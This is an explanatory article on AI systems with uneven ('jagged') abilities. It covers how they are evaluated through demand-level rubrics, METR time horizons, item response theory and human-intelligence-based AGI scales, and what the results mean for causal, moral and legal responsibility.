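# Testing AI systems with uneven abilities, and what the results mean for responsibility

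## What uneven ability in AI systems is, and what responsibility means

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has uneven, or "jagged", ability when it does very well at some tasks and badly at others, in a pattern markedly different from that of people. Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and images and then produce answers, code or documents on request. Researchers test them to find out where they succeed and fail. The results matter to anyone who must decide whether to rely on such a system or who is responsible when it goes wrong.

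Two events from one week in November 2026 illustrate the range. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. Alpöge found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model, according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. A day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

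*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presents a set of elementary questions. One question is how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from more than one leading company get it wrong. The best models answer nearly all such questions correctly on a single try, so users have little warning before they run into an error. A person who can help prove the Riemann hypothesis can surely count mugs, but we can't infer from these systems' success on hard tasks that they will succeed on easy ones.

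### How the word "jagged" came into use

The observation that AI has uneven abilities is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but could not come close to a one-year-old's perception and movement. The usual explanation of Moravec's paradox is that seeing and walking feel effortless to us because our ancestors evolved these skills over millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and takes noticeable effort. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe the paradox as a forerunner of today's problem. They also cite GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could handle complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but could not do simple arithmetic reliably.

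The term "jagged" for uneven AI ability dates from 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" in a paper on a randomised trial with management consultants. They meant that AI can do one task easily but be unable to do another that seems about as hard. Mollick later wrote in *The Shape of AI*, on the newsletter One Useful Thing, that the phrase was meant to describe successes and failures that did not fit human intuitions about difficulty.

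Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, posted about "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024. He gave the example of a model that answered wrongly when he asked which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports that Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and that Karpathy conceded he might have come across it. O'Toole thinks the earlier phrase probably inspired Karpathy's. But Karpathy also contrasted the models with the human brain, in which knowledge and problem-solving skills are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood, as Metz (2026) reports in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*.

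Examples of jaggedness become outdated quickly. Models no longer make the decimal error, and Metz notes that many of the other weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 have also disappeared. His own example, in which several chatbots told a man who had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away that he should walk, may soon be outdated too. Metz partly explains the pattern by developers' heavy reliance on reinforcement learning, in which a model works through thousands of problems and training strengthens the methods that lead to right answers. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can mark the result, and less well in creative writing or philosophy, where quality is harder to judge. On this account, models are strongest at tasks a computer can mark. That can't fully explain the pattern, because a count of steamless mugs is as easy to mark as a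 sum. The failure with the mugs looks more like the old difficulty with perception that Moravec described.

### Uneven compared with whom

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness an inherently anthropocentric concept. No single person is equally good at everything, so these researchers compare models with groups of people. Groups also have strengths and weaknesses; adults in general are much better at recognising faces than at multiplying six-digit numbers in their heads. A model is jagged if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the group's. A model with the same pattern would count as smooth, even if it fell short of people by an equal margin at everything.

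The comparison therefore needs a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a stated group of people. Morris and colleagues suggest a representative sample of adults for general purposes and a sample of experts where the stakes lie in expert work, such as programming that affects computer security. They also point out that their comparison tests both models and people without tools, although both usually have calculators and search engines. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) similarly argues that claims of "human-level" AI depend on the test and on who took it. For example, specialists average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, but 70% would be a poor score on counting puzzles for children.

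In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) observe that employers look for the skills that set candidates apart because they assume all candidates share the same basic abilities to perceive, reason and communicate. Employers don't ask a lawyer at interview to read out a table, for example. The researchers argue that this assumption is not safe for AI systems, and that a task may require a "hidden" ability that the system does not reliably have.

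In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) argues that the newest models are uneven in a different way from earlier ones. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, had early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and asked whether it was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He concluded that it "almost" was, and called it "Jagged AGI". He had already used that label in April 2025 (reproduced in Willison, 2025) for models so unreliable that it often took a human expert to work out where they were useful. In November 2026 he wrote that the problem was no longer simple errors and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

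In one trial, Mollick had Fable build a website recreating a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. Mollick checked the result himself and with other AI systems and found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The site also gave confident readings of the poems' rhythm and wording that took no account of Auden's own remarks. Fable fixed each fault within minutes of being told about it, but identified none of them unprompted. Mollick is not sure whether such faults are differences of taste, his own failure to say what he wanted, or a real weakness.

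This is one expert's experience of one model on tasks he picked. The mug question, published fifteen days later, is evidence that leading models still make some simple errors. The two findings are compatible, because Mollick mostly set long writing, coding and design jobs, while Kelly and colleagues looked for easy questions that models miss and found most of the remaining failures in visual perception. Users therefore have two kinds of fault to watch for. Any adult who looks at the picture can spot a miscounted mug, but a tone-deaf reading of a poem may get past everyone who doesn't know the poem.

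### Performance and capability

Most AI testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A system's performance is how it scored on those particular items. Capability is the underlying ability that evaluators infer from performance and use to predict results on new tasks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines capability as a property of a system that is latent, meaning nobody can observe it directly, and monotonic, meaning that having more of it never makes success less likely.

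Prunty and colleagues explain the difference with a high jumper. Suppose an athlete has a capability of two metres, meaning that she clears any bar up to that height and fails above it. Someone who knows this can predict that she will fail at three metres, but someone who knows only that she has cleared 85% of her attempts cannot, because the percentage depends on how high the bars were. She scores 85% if 85 out of 100 bars are two metres or lower, but 20% if only 20 are. A much weaker jumper who has only faced low bars may have a record of 95%. The height of the bar corresponds to what evaluators call the demand level of a test item, which is how much of a given capability the item requires.

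Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, puts the same point more formally, with mazes. Write ψ(π, μ) for the expected result of a system π on a single item μ; for a maze, this is the share of tries in which the system gets through. An overall score is then an average across items,

S = Σ p(μ) · ψ(π, μ),

where p(μ) is the weight of each item in the test. Put in more easy mazes and S rises, although the system is the same as before. An estimate of capability, such as the largest maze that the system can reliably solve, should stay where it was. Scores can also hide differences at the top: two systems that both get 99% may be far apart in ability if nothing on the test was hard enough to separate them. The price of measuring capability is that evaluators must know what makes each item difficult, and several abilities are usually tangled together in a single item.

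Prunty and colleagues admit that their high-jump analogy is simplistic, and it is hard to apply to jagged systems. Burden imagines a chess program that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur, which makes it unclear whether the program is good at chess. The equivalent high jumper would clear 2.2 metres but knock down a bar at 1.2 metres. The low bar may be higher than it looks, as it would be if picking out steamless mugs took a visual skill that people use without noticing. Or the jumper may be erratic and clear the low bar nine times in ten. A single miss can't show which explanation is right, because *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that a failed performance does not prove that the competence is missing.

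Prunty and colleagues hold that a weaker system whose failures follow from identifiable task demands is much easier to use than a higher-scoring one that fails unpredictably. If people know which demands the system can't meet, they can do those tasks themselves or check the results. Otherwise, they must check everything or accept a risk they can't estimate.

### Four senses of responsibility

Imagine a company that uses an AI system to draft a supply contract. The customer has sent its terms by email and the agreed prices as a scanned table. The system writes the clauses on delivery, delay and termination as well as an experienced lawyer would, but it misreads the table and matches the price in one row to the part in the next. A manager skims the draft, is impressed by the clauses and signs. Six months later it turns out that the customer has overpaid by €40,000. The question "Who is responsible?"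 can mean at least four things here.

The question of responsibility may be a request for causes. The misreading, the faint scan, the manager's haste and somebody's earlier decision to use the system on scanned documents all helped to cause the loss. Causal responsibility doesn't imply blame, since the scan is one of the causes and nobody would blame a scan.

Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame for what one did. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it, must know and be able to consider the action's possible consequences, and must be free to choose how to act. The manager clearly had control and a free choice, but it is less clear that she met the knowledge condition. If a human lawyer had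 drafted those clauses, the manager would have had little reason to suspect the table. Whether she should have known better with an AI system depends on what people knew about such systems and what anyone had told her. The system itself meets the causal condition, but philosophers disagree about whether a machine could meet the other two.

Accountability is the obligation to answer for an outcome and bear its consequences. The company's head of purchasing may have to explain the error to the customer and change the procedure, even though she never saw the contract and did nothing wrong. Liability is a narrower, legal duty to compensate for harm or suffer a penalty. A court might order the company to repay the €40,000 without finding anyone blameworthy, and the company might then try to recover the money from the system's developer. People mix these senses in everyday speech, and the Stanford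 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the concepts overlap and that debate continues over what makes moral responsibility distinct.

Responsibility is harder to assign in real cases than in the contract. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses over two years and contributed to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated and found software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. Leveson and Turner concluded that it was hard to blame any single person, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The philosopher Andreas Matthias went further in 2004, arguing that the less people can control or intervene in what a complex machine does, the less anyone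 can reasonably hold them responsible for it. He called this a "responsibility gap". The encyclopedia's view is more moderate. Many of those involved in such accidents could have acted differently, so there is still responsibility, but it is harder to find the person who should answer and make amends.

Tests of uneven ability bear most directly on the condition of knowledge. A developer that has seen results showing that its system misreads scanned tables can no longer claim that it could not have known. Whether the manager can still claim this depends on whether the results reached her, and perhaps on whether she should have asked.

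This raises two questions. The first is whether any set of test results could show that the system itself is morally responsible for what it does, perhaps for the clauses it drafts so well, if not for the table. The second is what the system's known strengths and weaknesses require of the developer who built it, the deployer who put it into service and the user who relied on its output. These people cannot wait for the first question to be settled, because the customer is owed an explanation whether or not the system is responsible.

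## Grading test items by how much they demand

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 had solved 79.8% of a set of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that this score is of little use for predicting whether R1 will solve another problem from the contest. The estimate is 79.8% for both the easiest problem and the hardest, and the score is a poor guide to results even on other mathematics tests. To make better predictions, evaluators need to know how hard each item is. They can look at which test takers solved it, measure how long skilled people take to solve it, or rate it against a written scale.

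### Difficulty from right and wrong answers

Educational testers have long used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each item from one table of right and wrong answers. In the simplest of them, the Rasch model, the chance p that a test taker succeeds at an item follows from

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d,

where a is the test taker's ability and d is the item's difficulty. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. One more unit of ability raises it to 73% and two more to 88%, while one unit less lowers it to 27%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table, so an item comes out as hard if few test takers solved it.

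The predictions depend only on the difference between ability (a) and difficulty (d), so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves them unchanged. Many versions also have a slope parameter, which allows the units to be rescaled. The scale therefore has no natural zero or unit, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. An ability of 1.7 only places a system above or below the others in the same table. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI progress built on item response theory, can merge many benchmarks because the scale has no fixed units, but Nguyen and Fithian note that the result is harder to interpret.

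The scale also depends on who took the test, because an item's difficulty is estimated from which test takers failed it. The question about steamless mugs would count as easy if the test takers were schoolchildren, and as hard if they were language models with weak perception. This causes less trouble with people, since one year's sixteen-year-olds are much like the next year's, but the population of AI systems changes every few months. Zhou and colleagues observe that two studies using factor analysis, a related technique, found different underlying factors in language models within a short time of each other. Adding new systems to the table may change the scores of the old ones.

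Users often care about tasks that no system has tried yet, so there are no answers from which to estimate difficulty. The linear logistic test model, a variant from 1973, instead calculates difficulty from known features of the item. Working time and written scales serve the same purpose, because evaluators can establish both without running an AI system.

### Difficulty in working hours

METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, measures difficulty by the time skilled people need. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) it introduced the 50% time horizon: the human working time of tasks that an AI system completes half the time. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks, usually six times each,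 and fits the curve

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t),

in which t is the human time. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success by β, and the horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human professionals two hours, not to how long the system works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. These professionals are as new to the project as a new hire, so someone who knows the code might need much less time. Joining short tasks together does not make a long one, so METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

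GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, and its successor o3 reached about 110 minutes in 2025. METR calculated at the time that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The tasks then became too easy, and in May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports METR's results from a new suite with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

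METR's time horizon trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92.

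All these horizons describe work in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other domains METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If a system's horizon were 40 hours in software and 100 times shorter in another domain, it would be 24 minutes there. The November update also included work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

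In some domains, the time a task takes people may be the wrong measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that in video understanding this time is only weakly related to whether AI succeeds. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If long tasks aren't reliably harder for AI than short ones, it makes little sense to give a system a time horizon.

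Nguyen and Fithian also found a problem within software tasks when they reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of the time people take with a flexible curve. Tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve predicted success on unseen tasks better than the straight line on all twelve measures they used.

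The time a task takes people also doesn't fully predict whether a system will succeed at it. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% figure is therefore an average across tasks, and a user who reads it as the chance of success on each task would be wrong about most of them. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. If human time fully determined a system's chance of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have ended in all successes or all failures, but 83% did. Tasks that take people equally long evidently require different abilities, and a system may have some of these and lack others.

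### Eighteen scales instead of one

Zhou and colleagues rate each item on many scales. Their method is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", and *Nature* published it in April 2026. It uses 18 rubrics, each of which describes one kind of demand at levels from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), with three example items for every level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities:

- attention
- verbal comprehension
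- verbal expression
- learning and abstraction
- identifying relevant information
- critical thinking
- knowing what one does and doesn't know
- understanding other minds
- logical reasoning
- quantitative reasoning
- spatial and physical reasoning

Five more cover knowledge: everyday knowledge and the natural, social, formal and applied sciences. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make an item harder without requiring more of any of these abilities.

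An item can be at the high end of one scale and the low end of another. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test taker must say where Sally will look for it. This item may be level 4 for understanding other minds, but it is level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers wanted level 3 on one scale to be comparable with level 3 on another. As a rule of thumb, they placed an item at level *l* if about one person in 10^(*l*−1) could solve it. Nearly everyone should manage level 1, one person in a hundred level 3, and one in ten thousand level 5. For knowledge, the levels run roughly from elementary school to graduate study. The rule guided the writing of the rubrics, and figures on how many people reach each stage of education support it. The team did not check it by giving the items to thousands of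 people, so the scales are comparable only to the extent that the rule is accurate.

The test items came from 20 existing benchmarks containing 63 tasks, among them law-school admission questions, olympiad mathematics, medical calculations and puzzles about dates. After removing doubtful items, the team had 16,108. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then rated every item on all 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings. The team ran 15 language models on the items: six from OpenAI, five from Meta and four from DeepSeek. The strongest was OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, so the study's findings about particular models are now out of date. The method doesn't depend on those models, and Prunty and colleagues have since used rubrics of this kind to compare AI systems with the demands of workplace tasks.

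### Three things that distort difficulty

Atypicality is how unlikely an item, or something close to it, is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet. A model may solve a famous puzzle because it memorised the answer in training. Without this scale, an evaluator would credit the model with reasoning it may not have done.

Volume is how much work an item requires, on a scale proportional to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs to complete it. Suppose a model adds two numbers correctly 95% of the time. If an item sets ten such sums and gives a mark only when all ten are right, the model will get the mark about 60% of the time. The item is much harder than a single sum only because it is longer, so an evaluator who ignored volume would underestimate the model's ability to add.

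METR treats the logarithm of human time as the difficulty of a task, while Zhou and colleagues treat it as a distortion to separate from difficulty. They disagree less than this suggests, because METR excludes tasks that people could trivially split into independent pieces, such as the ten sums. Still, a long task may be hard because it needs a rare skill or because it gives many chances to make a mistake, and a time horizon can't distinguish the two.

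The last of the three, unguessability, is the chance that a guess or an obvious shortcut gives the wrong answer. It is 75% for a question with four options and close to 100% for a good open question. The team scored it as a percentage, separately from the 18 demands, because it is a property of the question's format and not a demand on the test taker.

### Reading an ability from a curve

An evaluator measuring a model's knowledge of natural science would ideally use items that demand nothing else, but almost none exist, since even a simple chemistry question demands some reading. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep an item for a given scale only if its other demands are no higher than its demand on that scale. For example, they would keep a question at level 3 for natural science if it were at level 2 for logic, but they would drop it if it were at level 5 for logic.

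For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, this left 3,785 natural science items. The evaluator calculates the model's success rate at each level of demand and fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a characteristic curve, through the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, in this case 4.3. In practice the team uses the area under the curve, which normally gives the same number. A model with an ability of 4.3 would get about half the items at that level right, more but not necessarily all at level 3, and fewer at level 5.

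As with Burden's mazes, a different mix of items would change Llama's average score but not its measured ability. With 500 extra copies of each of the 699 items at level 5, its average would fall from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. In item response theory, adding another model could also change the result, but this calculation uses only Llama's own answers.

The method is weaker at the top of the scale. The battery contains few items that are truly at level 5 or above, so part of a strong model's curve is guesswork. The researchers force the curve down by assuming that every model scores zero at an imaginary level 20, and they give this assumption half the weight in the fit. This hardly matters for early models, which often fail at levels 3 and 4, but the ability score of a current model that seldom fails at level 5 would depend heavily on the assumption. Zhou and colleagues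 propose adding a second set of rubrics, from level 5 to level 10+, for only the hardest items.

### Comparing a system with a task

Once a system and an item have profiles on the same scales, an evaluator can compare them. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with four abilities, (1, 2, 4, 2), and an item with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). They don't name the abilities, but suppose they are spatial reasoning, logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and quantitative reasoning. The item requires no spatial or quantitative reasoning, and the system's verbal comprehension is well above the level required. But the item requires logical reasoning at level 4, and the system has only 2, so the system will probably fail. An evaluator who compared only averages would expect it to succeed, because the abilities average 2.25 and the demands only 1.25.

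The comparison also shows that the system fails because its logic is too weak for the item. Someone could improve its logic, or break the problem into steps that need logic only at level 1. Better comprehension would not help, since the system already has more than it needs. If the item needed logic at level 2, the system would have roughly an even chance of success, which is what an ability of 2 means.

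The profiles also showed that many benchmarks don't measure what their designers claimed. A set of civil service examination questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. This may explain some of the disagreement over whether language models can reason. Microsoft, one of the organisations behind the project, reports in its article *ADeLe* that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one.

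The 15 models had uneven profiles. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, so small models that had learned from the outputs of larger ones kept much of the reasoning but lost facts. Models that work through intermediate steps before answering were better at logic and mathematics, and also at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. The last finding rests on only about 300 items, and Zhou and colleagues advise caution.

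### How well the ratings predicted success

For the main test of prediction, the team trained a random forest for each language model instead of subtracting demands from abilities. A random forest is a program that combines many simple decision trees. Each one used an item's 18 demand ratings and its unguessability to predict whether the language model would succeed on it. The team compared this method with two others. One was a random forest that used averaged word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a small Llama model that the team trained to read the question and predict the outcome.

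The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item that the model got right than to one it got wrong. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A predictor that used only the model's average score would get 0.5. The figures in brackets are calibration errors, the average gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual success rate, so lower is better. All figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

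| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the trained Llama model ranked items as well as the random forest using the demand ratings, but it needed 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the forest took four seconds on a laptop chip. The ratings were most useful on new benchmarks. Word embeddings did slightly worse than chance there, presumably because the forest trained on them had learned which words went with hard questions in the old benchmarks. Six of the scales predicted almost as well as all of them, so the full set is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

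The results for o1, the strongest model, are less encouraging than the averages. The AUROC of the demand ratings fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, where the trained Llama model reached 0.70. The ratings kept a clear advantage only in calibration, with an error of 0.02 against Llama's 0.10. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to a shortage of very hard items, which leaves too few failures to learn from. That is plausible, but today's leading models are far stronger than o1, so the ratings' advantage in ranking new items remains unproven for the systems people now use.

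Publicity for the study gives higher numbers. Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks, and a researcher quoted in AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, a university press release, puts it at around 90%. Accuracy is easy to misjudge without a baseline. GPT-4o got 71% of the items right, so predicting success every time would be right 71% of the time. For o1, the same strategy would be right 84% of the time.

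### When language models grade the tests of language models

GPT-4o rated the items' demands, flagged faulty items for removal, and marked the answers together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was also one of the 15 models under test, which looks circular. If language models share weaknesses, GPT-4o may miss what makes an item hard and rate it as easy for the same reason that other models fail it. The evaluator would then misread the failure or attribute it to the wrong ability.

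In reply, the team compared GPT-4o's ratings with people's. Five people rated a sample of 900 items, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each item. They then met to discuss large disagreements and settled the rest by majority vote. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 conventionally counts as good. The people's agreement with one another before they met was 0.83. The markers judged whether answers were right by comparing them with the benchmark's own answer key, not by using these ratings, and a manual check of 100 marks found 98 correct.

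Zhou and colleagues regard predictive power as further support for the rubrics, but it answers only half of the objection. The predictions show that the ratings track something that affects success, but not that it is the demand named in the rubric, because ratings that merely captured what is hard for language models would predict their failures just as well. Only the comparison with people's ratings can settle that, and it is limited. It covers about 0.3% of the ratings, all five people were co-authors of the paper, and some of the hardest items were beyond their expertise. Their agreement with GPT-4o was lowest, at 0.75, for the applied sciences, which include medicine, law and engineering, where mistakes can have serious consequences.

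Removing faulty items raises a similar doubt. A researcher reviewed 50 items whose answer keys GPT-4o had rated as surely wrong, and agreed in 32% of cases, disagreed in 6% and couldn't tell in the rest. The team also dropped about 12% of the items because the two markers disagreed about GPT-4o's own answers. GPT-4o was later found to be the most predictable of the 15 models. Its ratings can't fully explain this, because it was also the most predictable under both rival methods, which didn't use them. Dropping items on which its answers were hard to mark may have contributed.

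Outsiders could test much of this by rating a new sample, with specialists for the hardest items, and by repeating the ratings with models from other companies. Even if the ratings agreed perfectly with people's, the rubrics could still miss some demands, because they describe demands that people recognise, and uneven systems often fail at things that people do without noticing. If a system keeps failing items at level 1, the ratings may be correct but the list of scales incomplete. The first version of ADeLe covers only text and has no scale for visual perception, so it could not have predicted that a model would miscount the mugs.

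## Profiles by domain, measured against people

Anyone profiling an AI system must first decide which abilities to list, and the profile won't show a weakness in any ability left out. Morris and colleagues compare three kinds of list: cognitive faculties (such as memory and perception), practical skills (such as coding and writing), and the tasks people actually give to AI systems.

The choice would have mattered a good deal for the supply contract with the misread price table. A list of practical skills would have shown that the system was very good at drafting contracts, which was accurate but would not have helped the manager. A list of faculties would have shown weak vision, but she would still have had to realise that this contract required vision. Statistics on actual use might have shown that many companies draft contracts this way, but not how often it goes wrong.

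Lists of faculties usually have only ten to twenty headings, so a reader can take in the whole profile at a glance. Lists of skills can be much longer. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, has 232 work activities by the count of Morris and colleagues, and its European counterpart, ESCO, has about 14,000 skills. That is too many to show in a readable profile, and anyone who picks twenty of them has to defend the choice. Skills also change as schools and jobs change, partly because of AI. Lists of actual uses suit policymakers who want to know which work AI is affecting, but a new ability enters the statistics only after people have begun to use it. Lists of faculties also have gaps, because they are modelled on people and leave out whatever people can't do. Researchers have yet to show that a system with high marks for a faculty such as working memory does better practical work.

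### Ten domains from human intelligence tests

For more than a century, psychologists have given people batteries of mental tests and recorded which scores correlate. People with large vocabularies usually read well, and are probably a little better than average at puzzles with shapes. Factor analysis reduces these correlations to a smaller number of underlying abilities. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model arranges these abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering pairs of items or scanning a maze. The middle layer contains broad abilities, including reasoning about new problems, stored knowledge and processing speed. The top layer is a general factor that accounts for the tendency of all the scores to rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests now follow this model.

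In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) turned the middle layer into a test for artificial general intelligence. They defined an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental abilities, which they divided into ten domains worth ten points each. They graded OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025).

| Domain | What the tests ask for | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
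|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, culture, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, finding typing errors | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New puzzles, plans, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and rearranging words, sounds or images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new facts, stories and instructions | 0 | 0 |
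| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Recognising, reasoning about and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, comparing, reacting, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain's ten points are divided among several narrower abilities. In vision, GPT-5 scored two out of four points for perception, two out of three for making images and videos, zero out of two for visual reasoning and zero out of one for scanning a complex picture. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage because they could not retain anything useful from one session to the next. In a typical question, the model has to recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day.

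Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for companies to train their models on the test, but two graders may reach different totals. The comparison with people is also looser than the definition suggests, because a score of 100% stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every domain, and many real graduates would presumably fall short of it. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is not an estimate for the systems people use now.

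A single weakness can lower scores in several domains. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, and Laura Hiscott trace many of GPT-5's gaps to perception. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete visual patterns, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text instead of pictures. Models also did much worse on another set of visual puzzles when an engineer enlarged them without changing their logic. Better perception would therefore probably raise the scores for vision, reasoning, working memory and speed. Khoja and Hiscott thought that only the gap in memory storage would need a breakthrough. Khoja nevertheless gave even odds that some company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028.

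Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the scheme's equal weights because a slow system can still learn and reason, while a system that retains nothing lacks something essential to intelligence. Reynolds suggests basing the weights on how strongly each ability correlates with the general factor of intelligence in people and how much other abilities depend on it. Reasoning gets 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, and speed only 6%.

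With these weights GPT-5's total would rise to about 64%, because its best domains count for more and memory storage, the ability whose absence bothered Reynolds, counts for 7% instead of 10%. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a formula that penalises very low scores and gets 24% from a slightly earlier version of the same scores. Nearly the same profile can therefore produce a total of 24%, 57% or 64%, depending on how the scores are combined.

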